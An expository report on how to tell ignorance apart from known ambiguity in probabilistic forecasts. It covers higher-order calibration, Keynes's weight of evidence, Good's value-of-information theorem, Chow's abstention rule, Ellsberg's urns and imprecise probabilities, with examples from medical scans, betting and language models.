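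The best argument for accuracy establishes that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some other set would be closer to the truth whatever happens. It applies to a single day's beliefs and doesn't depend on similar cases, real or imaginary. But it gives no reason to prefer one coherent set of beliefs to another. The man who is sure of rain on odd-numbered days meets its standard, because in some possible world he is exactly right.

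Calibration adds a test that he will fail within days. Accuracy scores would expose him too once the results came in, and since miscalibration is one part of the Brier score, someone who cares about accuracy already has a reason to care about calibration. But someone can care about calibration without having a reason to care about accuracy, as the doctor's case shows. So calibration is better understood as evidence about how someone forms beliefs than as the standard those beliefs have to meet. Bad luck can spoil a rational person's record, and a forecaster with no knowledge can have a perfect one. The woman with the tested coin and the man guessing about rivers are equally well calibrated and equally accurate, so neither standard shows which of them could do better with more information.

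## How does not knowing differ from knowing that the evidence is ambiguous?

Suppose a model examines an X-ray and gives a 50% chance that the bone will need a cast. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations that could produce this number. In the first, every scan that gets 50% is borderline. In the second, half of these scans clearly show that the patient needs a cast and half clearly show the opposite, but the model can't tell which are which. The model is calibrated in both situations, because about half of the patients will need casts. An expert who looked at the scans could not improve on 50% in the first situation, but could be right nearly every time in the second.

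In the second situation the model's uncertainty is *ignorance*, which more information or a better model would reduce. *Known ambiguity* is the uncertainty that remains when someone fully understands the available evidence but it leaves several outcomes or answers open. Researchers usually call ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, and known ambiguity *aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for a game of dice.

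A system knows that a scan is ambiguous only if the scan is borderline and the system has grounds for thinking so. A model that gave 50% for every scan without analyzing it would be right about the borderline ones only by luck.

### Splitting a 50% in two

A single probability can't express this difference, so Ahdritz and colleagues study models that make *higher-order predictions*, which can spread their weight over several possible probabilities. For a borderline scan, such a model puts all the weight on 50%. For a clear scan that it can't read, it puts half the weight on 0% and half on 100%.

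Let q be the probability that a perfect reader of the scan would give, and let p be the average of q over the spread. Then

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{known ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(q)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

The total is 0.25 for both scans, all of it known ambiguity for the borderline scan and all of it ignorance for the other. A total can also be a mixture. If a perfect reader would say 80% for half of the scans and 20% for the rest, the known ambiguity is 0.16 and the ignorance is 0.09. Averaged over all of a calibrated forecaster's cases, known ambiguity is the irreducible loss from the Brier score and ignorance is the grouping loss. Many researchers measure uncertainty by entropy instead. In the last example, that gives a total of one bit, of which 0.72 bits are known ambiguity.

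The spread is only the model's own estimate and may be wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model *higher-order calibrated* if, among all the scans that get the same spread, the true conditional probabilities have that spread. They prove that such a model's estimate of known ambiguity is correct on average over those scans. One outcome per patient is not enough to check for this calibration, because half of the patients need casts either way, but independent second opinions on the same scans can help.

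### Knight, Keynes and three tennis matches

Two books published in 1921 drew related distinctions. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind we can't. By this test, both X-ray situations are risk. A hospital with a long record knows that half of its 50% patients will need casts and can order plaster accordingly, even if nobody there can read a scan. So we can measure how often something happens in a group and still be ignorant about each member. Decision theorists have kept a version of Knight's terms, in which "risk" means that we know the probabilities. Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, strictly speaking, the only clear-cut cases of risk in this sense seem to be textbook ones, such as dice and coins we assume to be fair.

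The other book was John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability*. Keynes noticed that evidence has an amount as well as a balance. A new piece of evidence may raise the probability of a conclusion, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds to what he called the *weight* of the argument. He admitted he wasn't sure how important this was. In his *General Theory* of 1936, he advised against relying much on "very uncertain" matters. He explained in a footnote that he did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to his old chapter on weight, as *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts.

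Peden (2018) writes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* that philosophers still have no agreed way to measure weight. He defends Henry Kyburg's suggestion to give a range of probabilities and treat a narrower range as a sign of greater weight. He uses it to answer a puzzle of Karl Popper's, in which you give an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of heads and still do after a million tosses, half of them heads. The range goes from wide to very narrow, even though the unchanged 50% may make it look as though the tosses taught you nothing.

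In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described Miss Julie, who is invited to bet on three tennis matches. In match A, she knows both players' past results and present form in detail, and the players are evenly matched. In match B, she has never heard of either player. In match C, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other is an amateur, but not which is which. She would give each player a 50% chance in all three matches.

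The table applies the equation above to the first player's chance of winning. For match B, it treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The last column gives Julie's forecast for a rematch if she sees the first player lose.

| Match | First player's possible chances | Known ambiguity | Ignorance | Forecast after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| B | anything from 0% to 100% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 33% |
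| C | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |

Match A is like the borderline scans, and match C is like the clear scans that the model can't read. The 0.17 for match B is harder to interpret because it comes from assuming that all chances are equally likely. Julie has no evidence for that assumption, and she hasn't discovered any ambiguity in match B.

Ignorance also differs from having little evidence. Suppose Julie, who knows all about the players in match A, hears that one of them has a badly injured wrist, but not which one. She now has more evidence, so its weight has gone up, and she still says 50%. But her uncertainty is now almost entirely ignorance, which a phone call to the club could remove.

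Economists use "ambiguity" in nearly the opposite way. Since Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961, they have used it to mean unknown odds, so they would call match B ambiguous but not match A. In this report, unknown odds are a form of ignorance, and match A is the case of known ambiguity.

### A probability about a probability

The last column of the table reflects an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of his textbook on probability, he asks you to imagine examining a penny until you are convinced it is fair. You would give heads a 50% chance, and five tails in a row would hardly change that. You might also think it 50% likely that there was once life on Mars, but a single new fact could change your mind completely.

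To represent the difference, Jaynes introduced a statement $A_p$ for every probability p. If you accept $A_p$, you give A the probability p, whatever other evidence E you have:

$$P(A \mid A_p, E) = p.$$

You then put weights on these statements, and the probability you give for A is the weighted average of p. *Ap distribution* (2024), a blog post, describes this as a way to assign a probability to a probability. In *the ap distribution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that the idea differs from standard Bayesian statistics only in notation. A statistician would write Θ for the unknown probability, and $A_p$ is just the statement that Θ = p.

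This works well for a coin, where Θ can be the share of heads in a very long run of tosses. But there is no long run for Mars, which either had life or didn't, so someone with all the evidence would say 0% or 100%. Putting some weight on 70% makes sense only as a guess about how confident we would be after seeing the evidence we might actually get, such as a few more rock samples.

### When the question is unclear

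Suppose an X-ray shows both of a patient's wrists, one clearly broken and one clearly healthy, and a nurse asks whether "the wrist" needs a cast. The model may read the scan perfectly and still not know what to answer. This is an *unclear question*, which has several possible meanings, and the right answer depends on which one the asker intended. A better model or a sharper scan would not help much, but the nurse could settle the question by saying "left" or "right."

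So the nurse might get a 50% for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different response. If the model can't read the scan, it should pass the case to a radiologist. If the scan is borderline, it should report that. If it can't determine which wrist she means, it should prompt her to specify.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built a set of test questions for language models around a similar distinction. They started from questions with several right answers and produced three versions of each, making 539 triplets, which people then checked. One version asks the model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A version with a single answer could ask "Which faction fought for the king?", which the model either knows or doesn't. An unclear version could ask "Which faction did he fight for?", which can't be answered until someone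 explains who "he" is. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a model look up the answer or decline when it lacks the knowledge, and ask for clarification when the question is unclear.

Researchers often class questions with several right answers as aleatoric, along with borderline scans, but the two call for different levels of confidence even when the spread of answers is the same. If a model is asked to name a desert animal, it might answer "camel" half the time and "scorpion" the other half. Both are right, so it should be almost 100% confident in whichever it gives. For a borderline scan, a model might answer "cast" half the time and "no cast" the other half, but only one of these will turn out to be right, so it should be 50% confident in either.

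In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues class unclear questions as aleatoric too. Their example is "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model couldn't answer without being told the country. But the person asking can remove that uncertainty by naming the country, which isn't possible with a coin toss, so it seems better to treat unclear questions as a separate kind.

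### A covered coin, a digit of pi and tomorrow's weather

Before someone tosses a fair coin, your 50% confidence in heads reflects known ambiguity. Once the coin has landed under her hand, 50% is still right because you have learned nothing about which side is up. But a peek would now settle the matter, so your uncertainty looks more like ignorance. If she is never going to lift her hand, though, you are effectively in the same position as before the coin landed.

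The definition of pi determines whether the digit a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) places after the decimal point is even. If you put the probability at 50%, that reflects your ignorance rather than chance, because you have all the information you need and lack only the ability to do the calculation. A powerful enough system would know the answer, but no foreseeable computer could calculate that digit, and if you had to bet on it, you could treat it like a coin toss. You could remove your ignorance of the thousandth digit almost instantly with any laptop.

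Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is somewhere in between. A forecaster who has only a barometer may interpret it perfectly and give a 60% chance of rain when the pressure is falling. Given only the barometer, that 60% reflects known ambiguity. If she then gets satellite pictures and a computer model, much of her uncertainty will turn out to have been ignorance. Some will remain, because small errors in measuring today's air grow into large errors in the forecast. Whether what remains counts as ambiguity depends on how much better we think the measurements could get.

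### Does the line depend on who draws it?

Writing about engineering in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees no such way. Two engineers could therefore label the same uncertainty differently without either being mistaken. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still find the labels useful in practice.

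Both kinds of uncertainty can also occur in the same case. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies by nature, but engineers have to use past records to estimate how much, and the estimate improves as the records get longer. Much like Julie in match B, they don't fully know how large the ambiguity is.

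Reactor safety analysts find it hard to decide which label to give an uncertain input when nothing in their physical model is random. A report from PNNL, a US government laboratory, mentions the response that this difficulty is unimportant if it doesn't affect what the study contributes to a decision. The report's aim is to test this by changing the labels and checking whether the conclusions hold.

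A more serious problem is that researchers define the labels in conflicting ways. Suppose a language model is unsure of the date of a battle because its training texts contradict each other. Liu and colleagues count contradictions in training data as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues call uncertainty aleatoric when the outcome itself varies among cases with the same input. The battle had only one date, so under their definition the uncertainty is epistemic. A second case is a borderline X-ray in a hospital that also has an MRI scanner, which can show fractures that X-rays miss. Applying each definition to both cases gives three different patterns.

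| Definition | Contradictory texts about a date | Borderline X-ray, MRI available |
|---|---|---|
| Ahdritz and colleagues | epistemic | aleatoric |
| Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen | epistemic | epistemic |
| Liu and colleagues | aleatoric | aleatoric |

So a claim to have separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty means little until we know which definition it uses.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, reject the two-way split as "too crude" for language models. They classify uncertainty by where it enters: the input, the model's parameters, its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), or the decoding procedure that turns those probabilities into text. This could help a developer find out why a model gives different answers to the same prompt, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust an answer. Random decoding can vary the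 wording of an answer that the model reliably gets right, and a model with no randomness can give the same wrong date every time.

### What the system could still learn

The distinction holds despite these objections if we specify what the system could still learn. The equation that splits a 50% into two parts stays the same, but q becomes the probability the system would give after learning this, for example by reading the same scan better, ordering another test or asking the nurse what she meant.

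Suppose an expert reads a borderline X-ray and gives a 50% chance of a cast, and an MRI would change that estimate to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability.

| What the expert could still learn | Ignorance | Known ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0 | 0.25 |
| The MRI result | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Whether the patient ends up needing a cast | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row shows the problem with counting everything that time will reveal, since all uncertainty about the future would then be ignorance, even about a coin toss. For someone who has to act, it usually makes sense to count only what they could find out before acting. A hospital with an MRI scanner and a village clinic without one can therefore classify the uncertainty about the same scan differently, and both be right.

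Known ambiguity is harder to establish than ignorance, because it is a claim about everything the system could still learn. One way of dividing the cases, such as Fedorova and colleagues' split of a language model's answers by its chain of thought, is enough to show ignorance if the difference it reveals holds up on new cases. But finding no difference after a hundred divisions doesn't establish known ambiguity, because another division might still reveal one.

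## When should the difference change a decision?

The difference shouldn't change your decision if you have to choose once, between fixed options, and can't learn anything more first. Suppose someone offers Miss Julie a ticket that pays a dollar if the first player wins. She gives the first player in each of the three tennis matches a 50% chance, so the ticket is worth 50 cents to her whether she knows the players well or has never heard of them.

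Suppose an option gives you utility u (a number for how good the result is for you) if an event happens and v if it doesn't. If the chance of the event could be any of several values q, with an average of p, then the option's expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,qu + (1-q)v\,] = pu + (1-p)v.$$

The decision depends only on the average probability, not on the spread around it. Simeone reaches the same conclusion for a model with uncertain parameters. You average its predictions over the possible parameters, weighted by how plausible each is, and act on the result. Acting on the most plausible parameters alone can be a mistake. If there is a 60% chance that the probability of rain is 5% and a 40% chance that it is 50%, the average is 23%. The umbrella carrier, whose threshold is 10%, should therefore take the umbrella, even though 5% is more likely to be the right probability than 50%.

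Disliking risk doesn't change this. A cautious person might refuse to stake her savings on a match, but her chance of losing them would be 50% in each of the three matches. The difference does matter when she can learn more before choosing, when she will face the choice again, or when many of her choices depend on the same unknown fact.

### Paying to find out

Suppose giving a patient the wrong treatment means a loss of 1 and giving the right one means no loss. If an X-ray leaves you 50% confident in each of two treatments, your expected loss is 0.5 whichever you choose. If the scan is clear but you can't read it, a specialist who can would reduce the loss to zero, so her opinion is worth up to 0.5. If the scan is borderline, she will also say 50%, and her opinion is worth nothing. If your 50% scans are split evenly between the two kinds and you can't tell which are which, her opinion is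 worth up to 0.25 per scan on average.

An MRI that would move a 50% estimate to either 90% or 10% reduces the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so it is worth up to 0.4. But this depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose an unnecessary cast is a loss of only 0.1, while leaving a broken wrist without one is a loss of 0.9. At 50%, you would put on a cast, with an expected loss of 0.05. If the MRI moved the estimate to 90%, you would still put one on. If it moved the estimate to 10%, the two options would be equally good, so you could still put one on. The MRI is therefore worth nothing here, even though it removes as much ignorance as before.

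In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(a, k) be the probability that a test gives result k, multiplied by the expected utility of action a given that result. Then

$$\sum_k \max_a f(a,k) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k f(a,k).$$

If you see the result before choosing, you can pick the best action for that result, which may be the one you would have picked anyway. So free evidence never lowers your expected utility, and raises it only if some result would change your choice.

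Good was answering a question that Keynes had found "highly perplexing" in 1921. If two probabilities are equal, should we prefer to act on the one based on more evidence? Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, took up a related question in 1931 with the example of a playing card lying face down. The chance that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or about 23%. But if you notice a mark on its back, and know that only a fifth of the marked cards are face cards, the chance falls to 20%. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if the card is a face card costs 22 cents. You would buy it before noticing the mark but not after, so it is worth checking for a mark before you buy. On this view, evidence is valuable because it might change your choice. If you have already looked at all the evidence and are still at 50%, having more evidence doesn't make the bet any better.

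Ramsey had proved a similar theorem before his death in 1930, but his note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), remained unpublished for decades. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem is false as usually stated because its proof relies on assumptions that can fail. One is that the evidence is free, which is false when a test delays treatment or exposes the patient to radiation, even if there is no charge.

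People can also easily misjudge which kind of ignorance is worth removing. A 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), describes a company bidding for a contract. With his figures scaled up to give round numbers, the work will cost the company between $0 and $960,000, and the lowest rival bid will be between $0 and $1,920,000, with all amounts in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is $1.2 million, which gives an expected profit of $270,000.

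| What the company learns before bidding | Added expected profit |
|---|---|
| Its own cost | $10,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | $270,000 |
| Both | $290,000 |

The range of rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. If the company knows that bid, it can undercut it by a dollar whenever it expects the contract to be profitable. If it knows only its own cost, it still doesn't know how high it can bid and win. The two facts together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that knows both will never win a contract that loses money. These figures are upper limits on what any real investigation is worth. If the rival bid will stay secret, the company shouldn't pay its accountants more than $10,000 to study its costs.

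### Learning from the first try

Suppose you guess the results of two coin tosses, and see the first before guessing the second. If you know the coin is fair, you can expect to be right once. If the coin is biased to an unknown degree, with every chance of heads from 0% to 100% equally likely, your first guess still has a 50% chance of being right, but you can then guess that the second toss will match the first. If the chance of heads is q, the two tosses match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which averages 2/3 over all values of q. You can expect 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.17, correct guesses. Over ten tosses, you can expect about 6.8, compared with 5 for the fair coin.

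If you will face the same choice more than once, not knowing how well an option works can be a reason to try it. Suppose you expect two headaches this year. You know that one remedy works half the time, and you know nothing about another, so you treat every success rate for it as equally likely. If you take the familiar remedy both times, you can expect one success. If you try the new one first, it has a 1/2 chance of working. If it works, you take it again, with a 2/3 chance of success, and if it doesn't, you go back to the familiar one. That gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or about 1.08 expected successes. Trying the new remedy first is better as long as the familiar one works less than 5/9 (about 56%) of the time. With only one headache to treat, the familiar remedy is the better choice if it works even slightly more than half the time.

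### One unknown fact behind a hundred cases

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, each with a 50% chance of needing a certain drug. If the cases are independent, about 50 patients will need it, with a standard deviation of 5, and 60 doses will be enough about 98% of the time. Now suppose instead that all 100 ate the same dish, which has a 50% chance of having been contaminated, and that they all need the drug if it was. The expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 50. With 60 doses, there is a 50% chance that 40 patients will go without.

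More generally, suppose 100 cases have the same unknown chance q and are otherwise independent. The variance of the number of events is then

$$100 \times \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] \;+\; 100^2 \times \text{Var}(q).$$

These are the known ambiguity and the ignorance from the previous section, but the known ambiguity is multiplied by the number of cases and the ignorance by the square of that number. If the patients' common chance were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the standard deviation would be about 29.

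Ignorance has this effect only if the same gap in knowledge affects all the cases. If you can't read the scans of 100 unrelated patients, half of whom need casts, your errors will tend to cancel, much as they would with coin tosses. But a language model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

Someone who cares only about the average result can ignore the standard deviation. Simeone also considers an agent who wants the best result it can count on with, say, 95% probability. If you win a dollar for each correct guess, you can count on at least $42 from 100 independent 50% guesses. If one fact makes all the guesses right or all of them wrong, you can't count on winning anything.

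But shared ignorance can be much easier to remove. If each wrong treatment counts as a loss of 1, a laboratory test of the leftovers is worth up to 50 to the hospital, because one result settles all 100 cases.

### When to pass a case on

Instead of answering, a person or system can abstain, by declining to answer or passing the case to someone else. The confidence level at which to do this follows from the costs, by a rule that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs w, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs r. If your confidence in your best answer is c, answering has an expected cost of (1 − c)w, so you should answer when

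$$c \ge 1 - \frac{r}{w}.$$

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for abstaining, the threshold for answering is 75% confidence. With its confidence levels corrected to 80% and 65%, the 200-answer system gets a total penalty of 55 if it answers everything, because 55 of its answers are wrong. If it abstains on the 100 questions at 65%, the total is 45, with 25 for abstaining and 20 for wrong answers on the rest. The rule requires calibrated confidence, at least near the threshold. On a yes-or-no question, confidence in the more likely answer is never below 50%, so abstaining is pointless if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

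Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining, which is reasonable if there is a safe option. Suppose the wrong treatment has a loss of 1, and a removable splint has a loss of 0.3 whether or not the wrist is broken. The splint is then the better choice for any scan at 50%. But if you pass the case to another person, that person may be wrong too. Simeone points out that we can measure the value of abstaining by the result of the decision that the next person or system makes. Suppose referring the patient to a specialist adds a loss of 0.1. If the scan is clear but you can't read it, the total loss from referral is 0.1, far less than the 0.5 you would expect from deciding yourself. If the scan is borderline, the specialist also has an expected loss of 0.5, so referral brings the total to 0.6 and deciding yourself is better. Your confidence is the same for both scans, so a threshold on confidence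 alone would lead to the same choice for both.

### Matching the response to the source

A threshold can also make a system abstain when it has no reason to. Suppose a language model is asked to name a desert animal and is equally likely to give any of ten correct answers. Each answer has a probability of only 10%. If someone mistook this probability for confidence and applied a 75% threshold, the model would refuse an easy question. Goloburda and colleagues therefore recommend a different response for each source of uncertainty. We can add a row for evidence that is truly balanced.

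| Why the system is uncertain | Response |
|---|---|
| It lacks knowledge | Look it up, pass the case on or abstain |
| Several answers are right | Give one, or give the range |
| The question is unclear | Ask what the person meant |
| The evidence points both ways | Give the odds and choose by the costs |

Asking a question is worthwhile if the reply could change the answer. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without mentioning their age or health. For many people the answer is yes, but for someone with a stomach ulcer it may be no. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks how to treat a red, itchy rash. The system asks for details, and the person replies that the rash appeared the day before, after they tried a new scented lotion, and that they have no swelling or fever. The system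 then suggests a hydrocortisone cream.

To measure the benefit of asking for clarification, researchers had a language model make medical exam questions vague, for example by leaving out important details. They then tested four small open models on the vague versions. When a detector flagged a question as needing clarification, they replaced it with the clear original, as if the patient had supplied the missing details. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points across three sets of questions. Real patients would probably supply less, since they don't know which details matter. Because every question in the test was vague, the result also doesn't show how much time the system would waste by questioning people who had already been clear.

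### Are people right to avoid unknown odds?

Many people avoid unknown odds even in a single bet with nothing left to learn, where the difference shouldn't matter. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. You don't know how many of each color are in Urn I, but you have checked that Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn, but for both red and black, they would rather draw from Urn II.

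No set of probabilities fits both preferences. If you prefer Urn II for red because you think red is less than 50% likely in Urn I, you must think black is more than 50% likely there, so you should prefer Urn I for black. Many people still choose Urn II when it has only 49 winning balls, so the preference isn't just a way of breaking ties.

Ellsberg's other example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences violate the *sure-thing principle* of the statistician Leonard Savage. Adding yellow to both bets changes nothing when the ball isn't yellow, and makes both bets win when it is, so it shouldn't reverse anyone's preference.

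Ellsberg collected these answers informally, many of them from leading economists and statisticians. Some respondents followed Savage's principles. Others broke them and didn't want to change their minds after thinking it over, including Savage, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) surveys the many experiments and theories that followed.

Ellsberg thought that people were responding to how much they trusted their own estimates. He proposed scoring each option by

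$$\rho \times \text{best estimate} + (1-\rho) \times \text{worst reasonable estimate},$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is your confidence in your best estimate of the probabilities. Suppose that winning is worth 6 and your best guess is that there are 30 balls of each color.

| Bet on | Best estimate | Worst estimate | Score if ρ = 1/4 | Score if ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
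| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scores match most people's preferences, and the gaps narrow as confidence grows. Ellsberg defends the rule as sensible caution. If your best guess could easily be wrong, you may want an option whose value doesn't depend much on it, if you don't give up too much to get it. Simeone gives a more recent reason for looking at the worst case. If you estimate an option's value from past frequencies, the true value will fall short of the estimate about half the time. Someone who has to promise a result can instead use the worst value over a range of probabilities that has a 95% chance of including the true ones. The true value will then fall short of the estimate at most 5% of the time.

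Ellsberg also imagines a critic who believes in maximizing expected utility and says, "Stop asking irrelevant questions and whining about how little you really know." The critic argues that your best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, weighted by how likely you think they are, so giving them extra weight counts them twice.

One stronger reply is that, if you can choose your color, you can toss a fair coin to decide which one to bet on in Urn I. This gives you exactly a 50% chance of winning, even if someone has rigged the urn, so there is no reason to pay extra for Urn II. Ellsberg knew this and ruled it out by fixing the color in advance in his questions. But someone who doesn't care which color he gets should find it hard to explain why choosing it by coin toss would make the bet more valuable.

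Ellsberg's rule can also make free information unwelcome. Suppose you have chosen "black or yellow", and before you see the ball, someone offers to tell you whether it is yellow and then let you switch to "red or yellow". If it is yellow, you win either way. If it isn't, you are choosing between red and black, and you will want to switch to red. So you can predict that you will end up with "red or yellow", which you now score at 2.5 instead of 4 if ρ is 1/4. You should be willing to give up as much as 1.5, a quarter of the value of the prize, not to be told. You could avoid this by resolving never to switch, but then you would have to stick to a bet you no longer prefer.

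For a single bet, the argument for maximizing expected utility is stronger, although it requires you to settle on one best estimate even when you have little to base it on. Ellsberg said only that it was too early to call avoiding unknown odds irrational, and he admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised doubts for him.

Outside the laboratory, people often have good reasons for caution that are unrelated to Ellsberg's rule. The person offering the bet may know more than you do, you may be able to investigate first, or many of your other plans may depend on the same unknown fact. But a general dislike of unknown odds can make you miss better options. Ellsberg noted that his rule favors familiar policies over new ones, even when the familiar ones are risky. Someone who follows it when choosing a headache remedy may never try the new one, and so never find out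 whether it works better.

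## How can a report convey both the probability and how much is known?

Suppose you have to report the chance of heads for two coins. You have tested one thoroughly and know it is fair. You have never seen the other, and for all you know it has two heads. If you say 50% for both, your readers can't tell which estimate is based on testing. You could show them in several ways.

| Kind of report | Fair coin | Unseen coin |
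|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 50% | 50% |
| Spread over probabilities | all the weight on 50% | weight on everything from 0% to 100% |
| Set of probabilities | 50% only | everything from 0% to 100% |
| Probability, and what one head would change it to | 50%, still 50% | 50%, then 67% |
| Probability and evidential confidence | 50%, strong evidence | 50%, almost no evidence |

### A spread that narrows

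A higher-order prediction assigns a weight to each possible chance of heads. If you start by treating every chance as equally likely, the spread of these weights for the unseen coin narrows as you toss it.

| Tosses so far | Average | Middle 90% of the weight | Average after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% to 95% | 67% |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 50% | 27% to 73% | 54% |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 50% | 42% to 58% | 50.5% |
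| 500 heads, 500 tails | 50% | 47% to 53% | 50.05% |

The average is 50% in every row, while the spread shows the growth in what Keynes called the weight of the evidence. The last column shows this growth in a form most readers would find easier to use. Philosophers call a probability *resilient* if new evidence would hardly change it.

The difficulty is choosing a starting spread. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Nothing about the bag suggests which spread to start with.

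Even the rule "treat everything as equally likely" gives different probabilities depending on which quantity it is applied to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of ice in clouds, where the time the ice stays up is inversely related to the speed at which it falls. Suppose you know only that it stays up for between one and two hours. If you treat all times as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it stays up for more than an hour and a half. If you treat all speeds as equally likely, the chance is 33%. With enough data, the choice of quantity hardly matters, but people most want to report their ignorance when they have little data.

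### Sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and, more recently, Joyce have argued that sparse evidence may not justify any single probability, or any single spread. They instead represent a belief by a set of probabilities, each of which the evidence allows. For the fair coin the set contains only 50%, and for the unseen coin it covers the whole range.

If you hold a set of probabilities, you can decline both sides of a bet. Suppose your probabilities that a coin will land heads run from 30% to 60%, and a ticket pays a dollar if it does. You might buy the ticket for 30 cents or less and sell it for 60 cents or more, but do neither at 45 cents. Someone with a single probability must find at least one side of any bet acceptable.

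Henry Kyburg's suggestion to treat a narrower range as a sign of greater weight of evidence can fail. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have studied the coin, and one says it favors heads while the other says it favors tails. You have more evidence than before, but your range may still be wide.

If the set includes every possible starting opinion, evidence also can't narrow the interval. Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and your committee includes every opinion about which it is. You then see ten heads in a row, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely with the first kind of coin. A member who started with odds of 3.5 billion to one against that kind now says 50%, and members with even more extreme starting opinions fill the rest of the range, so the interval is still 0% to 100%. Walley accepted this as a consequence of including every opinion,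 and noted that including nearly every opinion can work well. If the committee's opinions had run from 1% to 99%, every member would now be more than 99.9999% sure that the coin was the first kind. But you would have to justify stopping at 1%, and you can't get that limit from the evidence, just as you couldn't get a single starting probability from it.

### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have such sets, because there is no good rule for acting on them. He imagines offering you two bets in quick succession on a statement such as "it will rain tomorrow".

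| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

You know in advance that both offers are coming, and you learn nothing about the weather between them. If your probability of rain is anywhere from 10% to 80%, Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 to you, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10, so it seems you may refuse either. But if you refuse both, you turn down a guaranteed $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who cares only about money would do.

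Elga considers several ways to avoid refusing both bets. You could bet as if your probability were 45%, the midpoint. But then you would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and if the evidence is too vague for a precise probability, it seems too vague for a precise price. You could become more confident of rain when you refuse Bet A, so that you then want Bet B, but then your own choice would have changed your mind about the weather. Or you could keep the same confidence in rain and follow a rule against refusing both bets. Elga objects that Bet B offers the same money for the same risk whether or not anyone offered you Bet A first, so your earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

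Some defenders of sets have replied by proposing decision rules that forbid refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, acknowledged that such a rule exists. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. They defend rules that allow you to refuse both bets, and say that the stricter rule leads to strange choices in other cases.

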